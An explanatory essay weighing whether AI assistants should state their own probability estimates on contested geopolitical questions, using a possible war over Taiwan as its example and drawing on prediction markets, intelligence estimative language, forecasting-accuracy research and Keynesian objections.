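# Should AI assistants give their own probability estimates on contested geopolitical questions?

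## What it means to put a number on a question such as war over Taiwan

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose chat products that run on large language models. People sometimes ask them about the future, for example "how likely is a war over Taiwan?" Taiwan governs itself, but China regards the island as part of its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States is Taiwan's main backer and arms supplier. Observers disagree about how near the danger is. Liu (2026) argued in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* that many of them overstate it and that talk of an invasion in 2027 spreads needless panic. War over Taiwan is therefore a contested geopolitical question, meaning one about future conduct between states or armed groups on which governments, publics or experts disagree, often even about how to word it.

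When a user asks how likely a war over Taiwan is, an assistant can give its own percentage, say 8% by the end of 2027. It can instead go through the considerations, from China's military build-up to the difficulty of landing an army on a defended coast, and let the user judge the likelihood. Or it can report other people's forecasts, such as a prediction market price or an intelligence agency's published view. People disagree about whether assistants should ever give their own percentage, and their arguments depend on what such a percentage means.

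An 8% chance that China will invade Taiwan by the end of 2027 is a subjective probability, meaning a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. It cannot be a count of how often the event occurs, because China will either invade by then or not. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if the invasion happens, and another pays $100 if someone draws a red ball blindly from a bag of 100 balls, eight of them red. A person whose probability is 8% would value the two tickets equally. Two people can hold different probabilities without either making a logical error, because they may have different evidence or weigh it differently.

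Each person's own probabilities must be consistent with one another. The probability that an event happens and the probability that it does not must add to 100%. A broad event must also be at least as likely as any narrower event it includes. For example, the chance that China uses some kind of force against Taiwan must be at least as high as the chance that it invades, and the chance of an invasion by 2035 must be at least as high as the chance of one by 2030.

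### What counts as war, and by when

"War over Taiwan" could mean a landing on the main island, a naval blockade, the seizure of a small outlying island or an exchange of fire between two patrol boats. Forecasters therefore write resolution criteria, the conditions under which the event counts as having happened. Without them, two people who agree about what is likely to happen can give very different percentages.

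*Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022), a question on Metaculus, a website that pools the probabilities of volunteer forecasters, defines invasion narrowly. According to a commenter who quoted the criterion on Manifold, a site where people trade with play money, China must have deployed at least 1,000 military personnel to Taiwan in order to bring the main island under its rule. Another commenter there asked about Kinmen, a populated island that Taiwan holds a few kilometers off the Chinese coast. An invasion of Kinmen alone would not count under the Metaculus wording.

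On Polymarket, a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays one dollar and trades at 13 cents corresponds to a probability of about 13%. Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*, a page that tracks Polymarket's market on the question, reproduces the rules. A Chinese military offensive counts as an invasion if it is meant to establish control over "any portion" of Taiwan, including inhabited islands but not uninhabited ones. Traders could still dispute whether the Pratas Islands in the South China Sea are inhabited, because Taiwan keeps a garrison there but no civilians live there permanently.

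In Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2027, will Taiwan publicly accuse the People's Republic of* (2026), the crowd on that public forecasting site put a 23% chance, early in the year, on Taiwan publicly accusing China of landing military personnel on the Pratas Islands without authorization. The question is about an accusation because outsiders can check that far more easily than a landing. For an exchange of fire, Good Judgment Open's *Will there be a lethal confrontation between the national military forces* (2025) set the threshold at two deaths, counting both sides' forces together. A fatal collision between coast guard vessels might meet that threshold without being anywhere near an invasion. By contrast, Manifold's *Will China invade Taiwan before 2027* excludes blockades, cyber operations and isolated incidents, so China could cut off the island's trade for months and the market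 would still resolve "no".

Readers can misread a deadline as easily as a definition. In mid-November 2025 the Metaculus page showed 0.4% next to the year 2026. This was the chance of an invasion in the remaining six weeks or so of 2025, but a casual reader would take it as the chance of one during 2026. An earlier copy of the page, Metaculus' *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022), shows that the entry for 2025 resolved on 1 January 2025, so "by 2026" meant before 1 January 2026.

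### The public estimates on Taiwan

Two of the best-known expert sources on Taiwan give no probability of invasion. In *Surveying the Experts*, a study for CSIS, a Washington think tank, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) asked 79 former US officials and China specialists whether the risk of a US-China military conflict over Taiwan in the next three years was higher or lower than a year earlier. Of the respondents, 41% answered "higher". That figure is the share of experts who think the risk has risen, and it counts someone who thinks the risk rose from 1% to 2% the same as someone who thinks it rose from 30% to 50%.

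The US intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026 was about China's plans. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) summarizes its finding that China does not plan to invade in 2027 and has no "fixed timeline" for unification, and that Chinese officials recognize a landing would carry a high risk of failure. Washington Examiner's *China pursuing nonviolent unification with Taiwan, unlikely to invade in 2027* (2026) turned this into a likelihood in its headline. The inference is natural but not certain, since a government without a plan in March can make one by autumn, and fighting can also start by accident. Reuters (2026) set the same finding beside a Pentagon view from late 2025 that China was preparing its forces to be able to win a war over the island by 2027. The two are compatible because the first concerns China's intentions and the second its capabilities.

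In the autumn, unnamed US officials gave a likelihood in words rather than as a number. According to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), they consider an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely because an anti-corruption campaign has delayed China's military preparations and because Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election.

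| Source | Date | Event or claim | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus question by casens | Mid-November 2025 | At least 1,000 Chinese troops deployed to Taiwan to take the main island, before 1 January 2028 | 10% |
| Polymarket, from Orrery | 29 July 2026 | Offensive to control any part of Taiwan, inhabited outlying islands included, by 31 December 2027 | 13% |
| CSIS survey by Lin and colleagues | 1–18 December 2025 | Risk of US-China conflict over Taiwan in the next three years, compared with a year earlier | 41% of experts: higher; 35%: unchanged; 24%: lower |
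| US threat assessment, from Arms Control Association | 18 March 2026 | Chinese plans to invade in 2027 | No such plan; no probability given |
| US officials, from The Straits Times | 1 October 2026 | Invasion before 2028 | "Increasingly unlikely" |

Only the first two rows can be compared as numbers, and wording alone could explain the three-point gap between them, since the Polymarket contract also pays out on an attack on Kinmen. The last row is hard to place because "unlikely" could mean 2% or 30%. Surveys that offer only verbal answers have the same problem. In Defense Priorities' *Expert Survey*, for example, respondents choose whether an invasion within five years is "very likely", "somewhat likely", "somewhat unlikely" or "very unlikely".

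Looser wording produces much higher figures. Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?*, a collection of dated statements, quotes the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as putting the chance of a cross-strait "crisis" in 2026 at 50% or more. It also quotes a Polymarket price of 2% for an invasion by the end of June. An assistant that reported either number as "the chance of a Taiwan conflict" would mislead its user, even though the number came from a real source.

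### The same risk over different time spans

Suppose the chance of an invasion is 2% in every year, provided that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through one year without an invasion is 0.98, and the chance of getting through ten is 0.98¹⁰, or 0.817, so the chance of at least one invasion in the decade is 18.3%. In general, a constant yearly probability p becomes 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ over n years. Multiplying the yearly probability by the number of years gives 20% here, which is close, but this method is far off at higher rates. At 10% a year, it gives 100% over ten years, while the correct figure is 65%.

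The formula can also be reversed to convert a probability P over n years into a constant yearly rate of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n), which makes forecasts with different deadlines comparable. The next table lists these rates for the Polymarket and Metaculus figures, including one for a full-scale blockade from the same Metaculus page.

| Forecast | Stated probability | Time left when stated | Constant yearly rate |
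|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, full-scale invasion before 2026 | 0.4% | 6 weeks | 3% |
| Metaculus, full-scale invasion before 2028 | 10% | 2.1 years | 5% |
| Polymarket, invasion by 31 December 2027 | 13% | 1.4 years | 9% |
| Polymarket, invasion by 30 June 2026 | 2% | 9 weeks | 11% |
| Metaculus, full-scale blockade before 2030 | 40% | 4.1 years | 12% |

The stated probabilities vary a hundredfold, from 0.4% to 40%, but the yearly rates vary only fourfold, from about 3% to 12%. Most of the apparent disagreement therefore came from different deadlines. The remaining differences match the questions' wording fairly well, with the lowest rates for a landing on the main island and higher ones for an attack on any inhabited island or for a blockade. Some of these differences surely have other causes. The forecasts come from different crowds in different months, and very low market prices tend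 to be too high because a trader earns almost nothing by correcting a price from two cents to one.

A constant annual rate makes forecasts easier to compare, but few specialists believe the risk is constant. The US officials cited by The Straits Times expect the danger to rise after Taiwan's 2028 election if the present governing party wins again. Forecasters also assign different risks to different years. Early in 2025 the Metaculus crowd gave 25% for an invasion before 2030 and 35% before 2035. The first figure works out at 5.6% a year. The extra 10 points for the next five years come from the 75% of cases with no invasion before 2030, which works out at about 2.8% a year. An answer of "2% a year" is therefore incomplete unless the assistant also says whether it expects the rate to hold.

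### How to tell a good forecast from a bad one

One outcome is not enough to check a 10% forecast. If China does not invade Taiwan by the end of 2027, the true chance could still have been 1%, 10% or 40%. Checking requires many forecasts, and the first thing to check is whether the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events given a 20% chance happen about one time in five and events given 70% happen about seven times in ten.

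A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being very useful. Suppose 20 out of 100 questions turn out "yes". A forecaster who answers 20% to every question is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 80% to 20 of the questions, 16 of which turn out "yes", and 5% to the other 80, 4 of which do. The second forecaster is equally well calibrated but far more useful, because these forecasts separate the likely events from the unlikely ones.

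The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, reflects the difference. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores 0.1² = 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.9² = 0.81 if it does. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. In the example above, the forecaster who always answers 20% scores 0.16 and the more discriminating one scores 0.07.

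Squaring the error rewards forecasters for giving their honest estimate. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is smallest, and therefore best, when p = q. If the true chance is 10%, a forecaster who says 10% has an expected score of 0.09. Raising the answer to 30% to look prudent increases the expected score to 0.13, and lowering it to 2% to look reassuring increases it to 0.096.

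For rare events, the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, barely separates a forecaster who says 2% from one who says 10%, though the difference matters to a shipping insurer or a family in Taipei. Showing which forecaster is better takes many questions, and full-scale invasions are too rare to provide enough of them. Anyone who defends an AI's Taiwan estimate by citing its track record is therefore relying on its record on other questions.

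Even a confident forecast can't be scored without criteria for deciding whether it came true. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?*, a Swedish institute's review of such predictions, quotes the scholar Oriana Skylar Mastro as giving, in 2022, a "100% chance of some sort of use of force" within five years. If no force is used in that time, her forecast gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. But "some sort" is vague enough that people could argue for years about whether force was used. The review also records that Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, warned in 2021 of an invasion within two years, and in 2023 again warned of one within two years.

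### Where the numbers come from, and whose they are

Forecasters commonly begin with a base rate, the frequency of similar past events, and adjust it for what is new. It is difficult to choose which events are similar. China has not invaded Taiwan's main island since the two sides split in 1949, but it did capture the Yijiangshan Islands from Taiwan's government in 1955, so the count again depends on whether the question includes small islands.

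Some people estimate such probabilities much better than others. Superforecasters are people selected for consistently high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and their pooled judgment is the usual human benchmark for AI forecasts. Skilled forecasters can still disagree. A comment on the Manifold page quotes a panel of forecasters who put the chance of an attempted invasion by 2030 at 43%, with a range from 20% to 70%.

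Prediction markets rely on financial incentives instead of selecting forecasters. Traders who think a price is wrong can profit by trading on that view, which moves the price. How far to trust the price depends partly on how many of them trade. Orrery counted about $16,400 of trading in a day on the 2027 Taiwan contract and advised readers to treat that day's one-point fall as a weak signal.

When an assistant tells a user that Polymarket traders in late July 2026 put the chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 at 13%, it is reporting an estimate. The user can look up the price, the date and the rules, and can blame the traders if the figure is poor. If the assistant says that it would put the chance at 8%, it is giving its own estimate, even if it started from the market price and lowered it. Reporting also takes judgment, because the public figures on Taiwan range from under 1% to over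 50%, depending on the event and the deadline, and the assistant has to choose the one that answers the user's question. It also has to choose its words, and the terms used about Taiwan are disputed.

An everyday assistant also differs from a forecasting system, which is built to search for news, run one or more models many times and combine their answers into a probability. AI forecasts now rival those of top human forecasters on one benchmark, but someone who asks a chat assistant usually gets an answer from a single run, perhaps with a quick web search, and may get a different percentage by asking again.

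## The case for giving a number when asked

People who want assistants to give a percentage point to what goes wrong when advisers avoid one, and their standard example comes from American intelligence. In March 1951, US agencies concluded that an invasion of Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". According to Sherman Kent's 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the wording, said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the official, whose staff had also taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

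The people who had approved the sentence disagreed about whether war was more likely than not. The estimate was the 29th in the series, and Kent wondered whether the agreement on the earlier ones had been real.

Similar wording misled John F. Kennedy ten years later, according to *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019), a book on how foreign policy officials handle uncertainty. The heads of the US armed services were advising him on a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. They put the odds of success at roughly three in ten but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". The officer who drafted the report meant this as a warning, in the way that a C is a fair grade, but Kennedy took it as an endorsement. A percentage would have prevented that misunderstanding, though it might not have stopped the invasion. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary,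 knew that the chiefs thought the plan unlikely to work and still considered it the best chance the country would get to remove Castro.

### Words with fixed meanings

Kent's remedy was to tie a few phrases to ranges of odds. "Probable", for instance, meant 75%, give or take 12 points. He cut the eleven grades in his first draft to five because analysts' evidence did not justify such fine distinctions. Many colleagues ignored the chart or laughed at it, but he was right that readers needed something like it. David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

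The agencies now have an official scale. ODNI, which oversees them, requires analysts who express a likelihood in words to choose from seven grades, each with a set probability range (*Analytic Standards*, 2015). The table shows the words each of the two scales uses for the same probabilities.

| Probability | Kent's phrase and its range | ODNI's phrase and its range |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Almost certainly not (2–12%) | Almost no chance (1–5%) |
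| 8% | Almost certainly not (2–12%) | Very unlikely (5–20%) |
| 15% | None: the chart has a gap here | Very unlikely (5–20%) |
| 30% | Probably not (20–40%) | Unlikely (20–45%) |
| 50% | Chances about even (40–60%) | Roughly even chance (45–55%) |
| 70% | Probable (63–87%) | Likely (55–80%) |
| 90% | Almost certain (87–99%) | Very likely (80–95%) |

A scale like this helps only readers who know it. The US officials who called an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely did not say whether they meant "unlikely" in its official sense. If they did, they put the chance at 20% or more, well above Polymarket's 13%. Kent also noticed that a reader who hears "improbable" for a 30% chance will probably infer too low a figure, even if the analyst has followed the chart. A person who asks ChatGPT about Taiwan has no chart to consult, and if the assistant printed the range beside the word, it would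 be giving a number.

### What rounding loses

Even if everyone knew the official scale, it would put a 6% forecast and a 19% forecast under the same label. This matters only if forecasters can tell such cases apart. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) tested whether they can, using 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran between 2011 and 2015. The volunteers gave percentages on questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

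The researchers first calculated the Brier scores of the original forecasts. They then divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bands, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band and recalculated the scores. Two bands correspond to phrases such as "we assess that", which mean only that something is more likely than not, and three correspond to low, moderate and high confidence. A forecast of 8% becomes 25% with two equal bands and about 17% with three. If a group's score on a question rises from 0.160 to 0.200, rounding has made it 25% worse.

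| Forecasts rounded to | Median loss, all forecasters | Median loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| ODNI's seven grades | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Three bands | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Two bands | 22.1% | 141.7% |

The average losses are mostly larger than the median losses, and reach 562% for superforecasters with two bands. Those averages are probably inflated by questions on which the superforecasters were almost exactly right, because even a small increase in a score close to zero is a large percentage increase. The medians are therefore the fairer guide.

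These results are strong evidence against answers such as "a real risk" but only weak evidence against a scale of seven well-chosen terms. ODNI's terms preserve more accuracy than seven equal ranges would because their ranges are narrow at the ends of the scale, where good forecasters put many of their forecasts. The study assumes that readers take each term to mean the middle of its range. If readers interpreted the terms as differently as Kent's colleagues did, more accuracy would be lost.

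Most forecasts of a Taiwan invasion are low, and the value of precision at low probabilities depends on the forecaster's skill. When Friedman and colleagues replaced every forecast of 14% or less with 7%, the superforecasters' median score became 32% worse, but the median for all forecasters improved by 0.5%. The difference between 3% and 10% is therefore informative when it comes from a very good forecaster, but may mean nothing when it comes from an average one. Readers should take an assistant's estimate of 8% as that precise only if the assistant's skill is closer to that of a very good forecaster.

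The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. Precision remained valuable across the time spans in the data, but all of these were much shorter than the several years that a typical question about Taiwan covers.

### Decisions that turn on a threshold

Suppose an electronics firm would lose $50 million if a war cut off its supply of Taiwanese chips next year, and it could avoid that loss by spending $2 million now on extra stock and a second supplier. On average, the spending pays off if the probability of such a war is above 4%, since 4% of $50 million is $2 million. The firm should spend the money if the probability is 8%, which makes the expected loss $4 million, but not if it is 2%, which makes the expected loss $1 million.

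In general, a precaution that costs C and prevents a loss of L is worth buying when the probability of the loss exceeds C/L. If the extra stock would save only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 8%. A firm that would go bankrupt from a $50 million loss should act at a lower probability than the formula gives.

"A real possibility" could mean 2% or 8%, so the firm cannot use it to decide whether to spend the $2 million. ODNI's lowest grade, "almost no chance", does not help either, because it covers 1% to 5% and the threshold is 4%. The firm cannot avoid the question by refusing to think in numbers, because if it does not spend the money, it is acting as though the probability were below 4%. Friedman and colleagues make the same point about governments, arguing that nobody can support a policy without believing that its chance of success is high enough to make it worthwhile.

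The firm could look up a public forecast instead of asking an assistant for its own. Public forecasts on Taiwan cover different events, and their yearly rates fall on both sides of the 4% threshold, so the firm's choice depends on which event would stop its shipments. A blockade would, and so might a scare that led insurers to stop covering ships in the strait, but there may be no prediction market on such a scare. An assistant can estimate the chance of the event the user cares about, which seems the strongest practical reason for letting it do more than report other people's numbers.

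The blogger Scott Alexander made a related argument in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026). He wrote that technicalities in the resolution criteria often decide prediction markets, whereas a user can ask an AI to answer the question as intended. Asking an AI is also fast and cheap. Alexander asked a specialized forecasting system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040, and it answered 7% after five minutes, for $8. A second system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, though their agreement does not prove any of them right. A team of human superforecasters could have taken weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars, which is why usually only institutions hire them.

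### Answers that can turn out wrong

If an assistant replies that tensions are high and conflict cannot be ruled out, nothing that happens in the Taiwan Strait will show that it was mistaken. Anyone can score a series of percentages against what happens. For this reason, Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, recommend contests in which numerical forecasts replace what they call "vague verbiage". Without numbers, nobody could have identified the superforecasters, the most accurate forecasters in such contests.

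Kent thought analysts often chose vague wording, knowingly or not, because it freed them from responsibility. He complained of verbs such as "appears" and "seems", which leave out to whom something appears to be so, and he wanted each key judgment to be "unmistakably ours". ODNI tells analysts not to avoid a hard judgment just because it might prove wrong. Friedman, who has talked with hundreds of practitioners, believes deliberate evasion is uncommon outside the top levels of government and punditry. He also doubts it works, since critics can give a vague judgment the worst possible reading after the event. AI companies have some of the same temptation to avoid giving numbers, because a bad estimate from an assistant could embarrass its maker.

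An assistant is in some ways easier to check than a columnist. Researchers can ask it a thousand questions in a day and record every answer, while a columnist makes a few predictions a year and chooses the subjects. But someone has to keep the record and publish it. A user who gets 8% in a private chat can't tell from that answer how accurate the assistant's other forecasts have been, and by the time a forecast for 2030 comes due, the AI company will probably have replaced the model that made it. The tailored questions most useful to a firm are also the least likely to appear in anyone's test. Accountability is therefore a reason for AI companies to publish a track record along with the numbers.

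### The user's right to ask

Adults ask doctors, lawyers and stockbrokers for their judgment and then decide how far to trust it. Supporters of numerical answers see no reason to treat someone who asks about a war differently. In their view, a company whose assistant can produce a reasonable estimate should not decide for users that they can't handle one.

A refusal can also mislead. "Nobody can predict the future" suggests that there is nothing useful to say, but the same assistant may well give a percentage if the user phrases the request differently. Alexander's article includes a suitable prompt, which tells the model to think like a superforecaster and answer with a probability. If assistants decline by default, only people who know such prompts get an estimate. Anthropic's published rules for Claude discourage deliberately vague answers.

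An assistant that declines to give a probability may not be withholding one. A chat model's answers can vary from run to run, so it may have no settled figure before someone asks. But if its answers always fall between 5% and 12%, that range is still informative, because many people would have guessed 1% or 50%.

Companies generally try to keep assistants from telling people what to think about politics, and Alexander mostly approves. But he sees forecasts as a middle ground between opinion and fact, because a developer can choose the method that predicts best on past tests instead of the conclusion it likes best. In his example, an assistant would describe what the country might look like under each candidate and let the user decide which outcome is better and whom to vote for. For Taiwan, this would mean estimating the chance of an invasion with and without an American promise to defend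 the island, but not saying whether Washington should make the promise. Only one of those two forecasts could ever be scored, because the United States will either make the promise or not.

Alexander also described asking two forecasting systems about a US-China treaty to slow down AI, which his political allies are working for. They put the probability at 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably too unusual for the systems and kept his hopes, though he admitted that this looked bad. The argument from autonomy assumes that users will weigh a number in this way, but few of them know as much about forecasting as he does.

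### An early public forecasting bot

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, released FiveThirtyNine, a free online bot that let anyone type in a question and get a probability. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gave "Will China invade Taiwan by 2030?" as an example question. The bot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, searched for news and opinion articles, summarized the facts, and listed and weighed reasons for and against the event. It then corrected for the negativity and sensationalism of news coverage, settled on a tentative probability and reviewed it before answering.

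The makers of one forecasting bot wanted to help policymakers reduce bias in their decisions and to improve public debate. They imagined forecasts beside news stories and social media posts, where a neutral source might calm people who were pushing extreme positions. They also hoped developers would soon build such bots into leading AI models, so every assistant user would have a forecaster. In their announcement, they conceded that people tend to trust automated answers too readily and that forecasts can be self-fulfilling.

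Phan and colleagues called the bot superhuman. They reported an accuracy of 87.7%, give or take 1.4 points, on 177 resolved Metaculus questions, against 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts and disclosed that interest, disputed the claim in a post titled *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*. It cited an outside check on different questions in which the result did not hold up, and noted that the bot beat the crowd only after a statistical adjustment to the bot's probabilities. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such studies, gives the bot's Brier score as 0.0934 with the adjustment and 0.0999 without it, compared with 0.0952 for the crowd, whose forecasts were not adjusted.

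The test also used past events, and a model may have learned some of the outcomes in training. Even a search limited to old articles can return one that an editor updated later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) lists many such leaks as a reason to distrust claims that AI matches human forecasters.

The proposal behind the "superhuman" claim could be right even though the claim failed, because a forecaster somewhat worse than the Metaculus crowd could still help the chip buyer. AI forecasting has also improved greatly since 2024. However, Warren Hatch, whose company Good Judgment sells human forecasts, objects in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that nobody has yet tested AI systems and superforecasters on the same geopolitical questions under the same conditions.

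### The charge of false precision

The most common objection to giving a number is that "8%" sounds like a measurement when it is a guess. The US National Intelligence Council said in 2007 that it used words because numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece by a former analyst, argues that even ODNI's seven grades of probability are too fine and proposes four. In 2011 Barack Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a certain compound in Pakistan, and according to Friedman their answers ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%. Obama later said that the percentages had "disguised uncertainty".

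The tournament data are a partial answer to this objection. Using three bands reduced the typical forecaster's accuracy by about 7%, and seven bands reduced it by about 1%, so using four would probably lose real information. About three quarters of the volunteers' forecasts were multiples of five percentage points. An assistant that answers "8.3%" claims too much precision, but "about 8%" or "between 5% and 10%" is consistent with how good forecasters work.

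The bin Laden case arguably supports giving numbers. Obama's advisers disagreed, and their percentages made this clear. If those at 60% and those at 95% had all said "probably", he would have wrongly thought they agreed, as Kent's board did about its own members in 1951. But the percentages didn't show how solid each estimate was. Friedman distinguishes probability from confidence, which is how good a basis the forecaster has for the estimate. A coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and a person who knows nothing about an election may also give a candidate 50%, but only the first figure deserves much confidence. ODNI requires analysts to explain both their probability and their confidence, and to say what new information would change their view.

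An assistant could do the same for Taiwan. It might put the chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 at about 8%, say its confidence is low because so much depends on a few leaders in Beijing, and add that a large call-up of reservists would raise the figure sharply. Low confidence would not change the chip buyer's threshold, but it would give the firm a reason to consider paying for further research. In Friedman's experiments with more than 600 national security professionals, explicit probabilities made participants more cautious about risking lives and resources.

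Alexander also expects that people who dismiss a human forecaster's 11% as fake precision will accept it from an AI, because they are used to machines talking this way in science fiction. He considers this an advantage. But people's willingness to believe a number isn't evidence that it is sound, and those who worry about false precision could cite the same prediction to support their case.

Where the evidence was too thin to give odds, Kent wanted analysts to write only that something was "possible", with no adjective. FiveThirtyNine had no such option and produced a probability even for an invalid question. Kent also knew that people could repeat figures without their caveats. When his office had to draw up tables on how another country might divide its nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist, it overprinted them in red with a warning not to use them without the accompanying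 text. An assistant can put its reasons and doubts next to the percentage, but a user can still copy the 8% and leave out the rest.

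## The case for withholding a number

Saying "about 8%" avoids false precision only if some number near 8% is justified. Some critics of numerical forecasts hold that for certain events no number is justified, not even a rough one. Others accept the number but object to an AI assistant giving it.

### Events that may have no probability

In *The General Theory of Employment*, the British economist John Maynard Keynes (1937) sorted future events by how well anyone can calculate their chances. Roulette has known odds, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so. For the prospect of a European war, or the price of copper in twenty years, he saw "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". On this view, someone who put the chance of war at 30% had no better grounds than someone who put it at 60%. The outbreak of war two and a half years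 later does not settle the argument, because Keynes's claim that "we simply do not know" is compatible with either outcome.

From his *Treatise on Probability* (1921) onward, Keynes held that some probabilities have no numerical value (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Historical appendix*). According to Dow's *Risk and uncertainty* (2019), he thought uncertainty was a matter of degree, depending partly on how much relevant evidence there is, rather than a neat division between the calculable and the unknowable. The probability of an invasion of Taiwan next month is fairly calculable, since satellites would probably show a fleet gathering. The probability of an invasion in 2035 is harder to estimate because it depends on leaders who may not yet be in office.

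Forecasting tournaments provide evidence against the strongest reading of Keynes, that every number is as good as any other. Rounding volunteer forecasters' percentages into broad bands made the forecasts less accurate. Nobody has comparable evidence for forecasts ten years ahead.

### Obama and the bin Laden estimates

Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, and the economist John Kay took up Keynes's argument in a 2020 book. King writes in *Radical Uncertainty*, a summary of the book, that most types of risk cannot be quantified. One of their examples is the conflicting advice Barack Obama received before he sent US forces into Osama bin Laden's suspected compound in 2011.

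*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects the published accounts of the debate over whether bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. The CIA officer who led the search put the chance at 95%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%, and most of the others said about 80%. The lowest figure, 30% or 40% depending on the account, came from a "red team" assigned to question the evidence. Obama replied that the odds were 50-50, "a flip of the coin".

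In *The Point Of Probabilities*, Kay interprets Obama's remark as recognizing that he had to decide without knowing who was in the compound, rather than as stating a probability of 0.5 that bin Laden was there. Friedman and Zeckhauser treat 0.5 as Obama's actual estimate and think it was a mistake. They argue that if estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% are equally credible, the president should use their average, 69%, so he apparently gave the low ones too much weight. Obama's later comments fit both interpretations. The Washington Times quotes him as calling it "a 55/45 situation" and then explaining that nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there.

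Bin Laden was there, but one outcome cannot show whose estimate was best. Morell said the advisers all had the same intelligence and differed because of their past experience. He had worked on the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons and had become wary of partial evidence. The spread from 30% to 95% therefore reflected the advisers' histories and assigned roles as well as the facts about the compound, and Obama could not have learned this from the percentages alone.

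### Three ways to justify a forecast

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) describe three ways a forecaster could justify a number to a skeptic. The forecaster can count similar past events, as car insurers do, or calculate from a trusted theory, as scientists do when they use physics and the record of small asteroid impacts to estimate the risk of a huge one. A forecaster who can do neither can point to a record of good judgment on other questions.

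They argue that all three grounds for an estimate fail in the case of human extinction caused by AI. Nothing like it has happened, no theory predicts it, and skill at forecasting elections isn't evidence of skill at forecasting extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the risk by 2100 at 0.38%, while a quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

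Forecasts of war over Taiwan do better on this test. There have been many territorial disputes and seaborne invasions, although forecasters must choose which of them resemble this case. No theory yields a probability, but geopolitical forecasters can build up track records, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "invaluable" in that field. They also largely accept that unique events can have probabilities. They object to basing public policy on forecasts of AI extinction, so anyone who applies their objection to a user's question about Taiwan is extending it.

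One of their technical points applies in a weaker form. They imagine a forecaster who is perfect except for never going below 1%, even when the true chance is one in a million. Exposing that flaw with Brier scores would take something like a trillion forecasts. The public estimates on Taiwan are much larger than one in a million, so exposing a similar flaw would take fewer forecasts. Suppose 100 unrelated events each have a 2% chance, and one forecaster gives 2% to all of them while another gives 8%. The first gets the better Brier score if fewer than five of the events happen, which has a 95% chance. Asking a hundred questions is feasible, but finding a hundred unrelated ones about war would be difficult, since one war can make others more likely.

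### Bets reveal a number, or perhaps a range

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, reply to Keynes that anyone who acts under uncertainty already has a probability, whether or not they state it. Friedman and Zeckhauser would find it by offering a person a choice between two bets with the same prize, one that pays if a foreign leader falls and one that pays if the person draws a red marble from an urn. They would change the mix of marbles until the person had no preference between the bets. The share of red marbles would then equal the person's probability that the leader falls.

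Bets also show why degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a person is 51% sure that a statement is true and 51% sure that it is false. This person would pay 51 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for one worth a dollar if it is false. Together the tickets cost $1.02 and pay $1, so the person loses 2 cents whether or not the statement is true.

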